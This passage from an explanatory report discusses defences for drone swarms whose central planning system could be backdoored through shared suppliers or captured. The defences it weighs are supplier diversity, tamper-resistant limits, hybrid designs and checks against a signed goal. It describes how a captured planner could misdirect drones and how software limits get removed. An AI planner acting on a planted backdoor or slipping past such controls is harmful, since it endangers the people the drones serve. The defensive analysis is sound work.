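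These correlations are only indirect evidence that an attacker could capture several suppliers' models at once. A backdoor planted at one supplier also appears in the others' models if they share a base model, a training dataset or an update server that the attacker can reach, but models can all struggle with smoke without sharing any of these. A buyer should therefore ask each supplier where its components come from as well as comparing test results.

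Diverse policies take more testing. If testers need 3,000 clean runs to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, four policies need 12,000, plus further tests of how they behave together. Using more suppliers also makes a small breach more likely. If each of four suppliers has an independent 1 percent chance of delivering a backdoor, the chance of at least one backdoor is about 4 percent, up from 1 percent with a single supplier, but the chance that all four deliver one is only 1 in 100 million. Performance may drop less than one might expect, since *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites work showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree on individual cases.

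### Limits the planner cannot change

The separate processor that carries out stop orders could also enforce fixed limits, such as a boundary, a maximum speed or a ban on attacking without current permission. If the planner ordered a drone out of the search area, the processor would turn it back. Someone other than the planner's operator should load the limits.

Such limits restrict the damage but don't correct the planner's goal. A planner can still neglect the valley without leaving the search area. The limits can also obstruct a legitimate commander. If a caller reports stranded people 200 meters beyond the boundary, the drones won't go there until someone with the right key changes the boundary. A wider boundary avoids this problem but lets a captured planner send the drones farther.

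Limits also fail if the people who set them make the same mistake as the planner. In Orlando, the rotation that misaligned the show also moved the boundary toward the audience. If a second crew member had loaded the boundary from separately surveyed coordinates, the two positions would not have matched, which might have prompted a check.

Anyone who can replace a drone's software may be able to remove its limits. The "1001" software lifted DJI's restrictions on height, distance and no-fly zones, so those limits did little to restrain the drones' own users. Shakirov writes that the change was irreversible. Limits built into separate, tamper-resistant hardware would be harder to remove, but they would add weight and cost, and the manufacturer could not easily correct mistakes after delivery.

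### A mixed design

In the hybrid that Vásárhelyi prefers, a central planner makes most decisions. The drones handle last-moment collision avoidance, and they might also resolve local conflicts among themselves, carry out cooperative tasks that need constant adaptation, and do the first processing of sensor data. Vásárhelyi chose this division for practical reasons, and it gives only partial protection against capture. If collision avoidance overrides the planner's orders, a captured planner cannot easily make drones ram each other, but it can still send all twenty to the wrong hillside because it sets the goal and assigns the tasks.

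For more protection, a designer could have each drone compare its task with a signed copy of the goal and refuse tasks that don't fit. The drones would then reject an order to photograph a café during a wildfire. They might also reject a useful order the designer had not foreseen, such as flying to a café where evacuees are sheltering.

Mixed designs also make each drone more expensive, because it needs more sensors, more computing power and software that can handle failures without a pilot if it is to make local decisions. Engineers have to test the planner, the local rules and how the two interact. For example, a planner might keep sending two drones through a narrow gap while their avoidance rule keeps turning them back, until their batteries run low.

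Software that runs locally on each drone can also become a hidden form of central control. If every drone runs the same avoidance software, a flaw in it could ground or scatter the whole group, even if the planner works well. Using avoidance software from two suppliers would reduce that risk, but engineers would then have to show that two drones running different versions don't turn toward the same side when they meet.
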